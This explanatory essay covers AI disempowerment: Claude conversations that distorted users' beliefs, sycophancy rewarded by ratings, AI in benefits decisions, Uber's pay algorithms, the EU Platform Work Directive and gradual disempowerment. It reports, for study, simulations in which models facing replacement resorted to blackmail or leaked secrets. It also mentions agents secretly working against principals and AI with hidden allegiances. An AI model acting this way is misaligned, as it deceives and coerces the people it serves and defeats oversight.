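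The study found signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

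Rating errors could also push the figures up. If the models wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand, the mistakes would outnumber the severe cases of distorted belief in the results. The main model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would count as agreement. The study is better evidence that these patterns exist, and of where they are concentrated, than of how common they are.

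An assistant that increased people's options would not necessarily prevent these harms. Someone who wrongly believes that their family is spying on them can still do everything they could do before, so Klyubin's measure might not change. Heitzig and Potham's measure could reflect the harm, because false beliefs make people worse at attaining their goals, but only if the system had identified the beliefs as false. The Empower method seems better suited to the problem of scripted messages, since it would leave the user to decide what to tell a partner.

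### Why an operator might not want it

Users' approval may discourage developers from giving an AI system this objective. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer. A company that trains on ratings could therefore unintentionally make its assistant more disempowering, much as OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

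Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The cause is unclear, because the mix of people submitting ratings may also have changed. Some users may also prefer to defer to an assistant and be content with the result, but it isn't possible to tell this from a transcript.

An operator that earns commissions has a more direct reason to refuse, because it loses sales of the $560 flight when it shows travellers the $500 one. The same methods would work against people. Myers and colleagues warn that changing one sign in the objective produces a system that minimises someone's power, and that a politician might use such a system on opponents.

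Operators might accept a limit more readily than a new objective. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could serve its principal in the usual way but avoid any action expected to reduce people's overall power below its present level. This could stop an assistant from locking users in or excluding bystanders. It might not stop the assistant from steering users, because a traveller who never hears about the $500 flight has no less power than before they asked.

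## Institutions that delegate to AI: workers, citizens and those in command

An AI system can serve its principal faithfully and still harm people if the principal is an institution with power over them. People who apply for public benefits or drive for a ride-hailing app did not choose the institution's software and often have no good alternative.

### One benefits decision

Suppose a law grants £90 a week in housing support to people who earn less than £300 a week on average. An applicant who works irregular shifts earned £500 last week and £100 in each of the three weeks before. Her average is £200, so she qualifies, but the agency's AI system uses only last week's earnings and refuses her.

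This refusal came at the end of a chain of delegation. Voters elected a legislature, the legislature instructed an agency, the agency hired a vendor, and the vendor set up the AI system. The table shows what may go unseen at each step and what changes when AI replaces the officials in the middle.

| Agent and principal | What the principal may not see | What changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, for voters | That the budget is too small for the support promised | A cut can take effect through a changed setting, with no office closures to protest against |
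| Agency, for the legislature | How many eligible people it turned away | Fewer caseworkers know about the problem and could report it |
| Vendor, for the agency | How it chose the system's rules, and how its tests went | The agency loses the staff who could judge the vendor's work |
| AI system, for the vendor | Which facts led to a refusal | The same error affects every similar applicant |

The agency's contract can make matters worse. If it pays the vendor 5% of the money saved, refusing this applicant earns the vendor £4.50 a week, the same as refusing someone who doesn't qualify. Auditors can find payments to ineligible people in the accounts, but a wrongful refusal may go unnoticed unless the applicant complains. The agency may also find it hard to object. Stocker and Lehr warn that when people rely on ready-made commercial AI agents, the usual direction of influence between principal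 and agent can reverse. Similarly, an agency that can no longer process claims without its vendor may adapt its policy to the product.

A human caseworker might have asked the applicant for four payslips, or refused her out of prejudice. AI removes both possibilities. It also lets the agency correct an error for everyone at once and rerun old cases, which would be very slow with 500 caseworkers. But somebody has to notice the error first, and applicants notice it soonest. LaCroix observes that in predictive policing, the communities a system affects most have the least access to correcting it.

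### AI agents that supervise other AI agents

The agency could also divide the work among several AI agents. One reads bank statements, another checks the rules, and a supervising agent combines their reports into a decision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* explains why the supervisor will miss relevant information. Each subordinate agent receives information that the others do not automatically get, and the supervisor would have to process every document, tool result and reasoning step to be fully informed. For example, the agent that reads the statements might report only "£500 last week", and the supervisor would not learn about the three poor weeks.

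Human supervisors usually lack the time to check everything. An AI supervisor can keep working, but it can consider only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long texts.

The paper mainly concerns AI agents that pursue aims of their own. It treats an AI agent that secretly works against its principal as hidden action, and one that behaves well only until it has gained its principal's trust as hidden information. Its evidence includes simulations in which models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. A careless summary is enough to cause the shift worker's refusal, even if the AI agent has no aims of its own.

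Better technology might one day let supervisors observe everything their subordinates do, but the paper argues that if monitoring cost nothing, there would be little reason to delegate. That argument applies to checking every case, but a supervisor could instead reread the original documents for a random sample. The agency could also store those documents with each decision, so that anyone hearing an appeal sees all four weeks of income.

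### Drivers managed by algorithm

Many workers already have software in place of a manager. In economic terms, an Uber driver is the company's agent, but here the principal has the hidden information. Uber knows what the passenger paid and how it decided which driver to offer the trip to.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data protection law to get their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. Until 2023, fares depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Uber then introduced dynamic pricing, in which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately, partly for reasons the company does not disclose. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, and has since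 banned them from asking. Before the ban, one driver asked a passenger and found that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

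Uber says that its average share of the fare has stayed at about 25%, and the records support this. But the pattern across trips has changed. Uber loses money on some trips and takes more than half the fare on others, and its share tends to be largest when the fare is high. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic.

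Pay also became harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. This worked well for 2022, failed completely for 2023 and worked again for 2024. Experienced drivers probably had to relearn which trips paid well.

The drivers volunteered their records, and some may have done so because they were already unhappy with Uber. The sample is also a small part of a workforce of about 100,000. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period.

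Uber does not pay drivers to wait, so each driver earns less when more of them share the same number of trips. Suppose passengers in one area take 40 trips an hour and each trip pays a driver £10. Twenty drivers would earn £20 an hour each. If Uber recruits five more, each earns £16, while passengers get a car sooner and Uber still pays drivers £400 an hour in total. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

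Uber's secrecy about how it divides each fare is better evidence of exploitation than the fall in pay, because pay can also fall in a fair market. Uber gains from knowing the split, and it forbids drivers to find it out in the only way open to them. Drivers accepted the new terms, but one said that they had no other option.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

British drivers are outside the European Union, whose first law to protect such workers addresses many of their complaints. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its main requirements are:

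- If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, courts must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons.
- Platforms must tell workers which main factors their automated systems use in decisions about pay and assignments, and how much each factor counts.
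- Platforms may not use these systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union, or to collect data about them while they are off duty.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

All of these rules except the presumption of employment also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. But the directive does not require a human to approve each pay offer, or require platforms to disclose the customer's fare. The driver would not have learned about the £64 from a notice that pay depends on distance, time and demand.

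Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, while about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. Two of the late states, Spain and Belgium, already protect some workers through their own presumptions of employment, introduced in 2021 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

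The European Commission can take states that implement directives late to court. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Some governments may still be waiting, hoping that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked it to.

A state can also meet the deadline with a weak law. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported in July that Estonia's draft left out the presumption of employment, which pleased the delivery and ride-hailing companies Bolt and Wolt. The article says the directive had dropped the presumption, but Article 5 requires one. Poland missed the deadline, but its draft is much stricter. The draft would let labour inspectors start reclassifying workers without waiting for a complaint, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers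 Directive* (2026).

### Refusal as a check on power

Employment law assumes that institutions need workers, which gives workers some bargaining power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need protects people much more widely than they realise, and that AI could remove it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
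2. People keep these institutions in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without intending to, because the institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose influence of both sorts.
4. Where an institution already gains from something that harms people, AI will help it do more of the same.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the law.
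6. If the failures reinforce each other, people could permanently lose the power to affect what happens to them.

Governments illustrate the second step. They need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they have reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the police, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in a future with AI to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with AI might need its citizens as little, even if the AI obeyed it perfectly.

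The same reasoning applies to a sudden seizure of power. A leader who wants to cancel an election needs many people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse, resign or warn the public. If AI systems could do these people's work and obeyed only the leader, a small group could attempt what now takes thousands of people. An AI system might also have a hidden allegiance to someone other than the officials who believe they control it.

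An unlawful order is more likely to meet a refusal if it needs many people to carry it out. If it needs 1,000 officials and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If it needs 1,000 copies of one AI model that all respond alike, and the model has a 1% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that none will. The calculation for officials is too optimistic, because those who face the same threats tend to give in together. One refusal also rarely stops an order, though it can make the order public.

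Delegating to machines may also change what people in command ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Participants asked for more cheating when they did not have to tell the machine precisely what to do. A minister who would hesitate to tell officials to reject valid claims might find it easier to tell an AI system to cut spending by 8%.

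### Whether people would let this happen

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which a loss of human influence leads to further loss but, he argues, none in which it provokes a reaction that slows it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. Fear of losing their influence could similarly lead people to organise while they still have it.

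Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but reply that companies would use their growing wealth to sway both the law and public opinion, and that strikes achieve less when AI can replace the strikers. Europeans did organise against management by algorithm and won the Platform Work Directive, but only four of the 27 member states had put it into effect by the deadline two years later. Resistance therefore seems likely, but it may come too slowly, and it will be most effective while institutions still need people.

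The need for human cooperation has also sometimes been a poor safeguard. Soldiers and officials have carried out genocides, and officials who are free to refuse orders can do so out of prejudice as well as conscience. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this history. They claim only that regimes that depended on people left those people some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is more plausible than the stronger claim that refusal prevents atrocities.

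The comparison with oil states has exceptions too. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. A country whose courts and elections work well when AI arrives might likewise keep them. But courts depend on people who will enforce their judgments against the government, so it matters whether people or AI systems do the enforcing.

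Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. But its refusal would last only as long as nobody in command could retrain or replace it. A leader cannot retrain a thousand officials overnight. A leader who had replaced those officials with AI would also have few people left to notice or stop a system that no longer obeyed.

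### Giving participants a hold on the institution

If institutions come to need people less, those people will depend more on formal rights. The most familiar is the right to appeal to a human. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to employ enough competent people to oversee automated decisions, gives those people authority to override the decisions, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. This restores a little of the freedom to refuse that human managers had. The rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

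Appeals help only the people who make them. If an AI system wrongly refuses support to 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers correct 60 of those cases, 940 people still go without support. The agency could help them by rerunning every similar case whenever an appeal succeeds. AI would make this cheap, but the agency has little reason to do it unless the law requires it.

Access to records has better evidence behind it, since the study of Uber's pay would have been impossible without it. A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times. After Uber changed its data in 2022, they could not calculate its share of fares for a year. Few drivers could have done this work alone. In the winter of 2024–25, Uber began to show drivers its average share each week, though not its share of each trip. Even when records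 reveal a bad deal, they do not give anyone the power to change it.

Independent auditors can add expertise and choose what to measure. Uber calculates its share of fares after deducting passenger discounts, while Binns and colleagues used the full fare because Uber decides to give the discounts. An institution that audits itself will usually choose the more flattering measure. Platforms carry out the directive's two-yearly evaluations themselves, so the value of these evaluations will depend on how far workers' representatives can challenge them.

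Unlike auditors, elected representatives can bargain over the rules. The directive requires platforms to give these representatives detailed information about automated systems before using or changing the systems. In ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, the researcher Kaire Holts said that one company had lobbied heavily over the Estonian law, while representatives of platform workers seemed to be absent from the talks. The government chose the minimum version of the law. It might have done so anyway, so this is only weak evidence that representatives would have changed the result. Benefit applicants are harder to represent than drivers, because many apply once and never meet each other.

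Shared ownership would go furthest, since drivers who owned the app would have no reason to hide fares from themselves. Binns and colleagues mention that other ownership structures with better conditions are imaginable, but do not test one. They also cite research in which workers found Wolt's algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's, so treatment can vary even among companies with ordinary owners. A cooperative with 50,000 members would still have to hire managers and buy software, and its members would need records and audits to check both.
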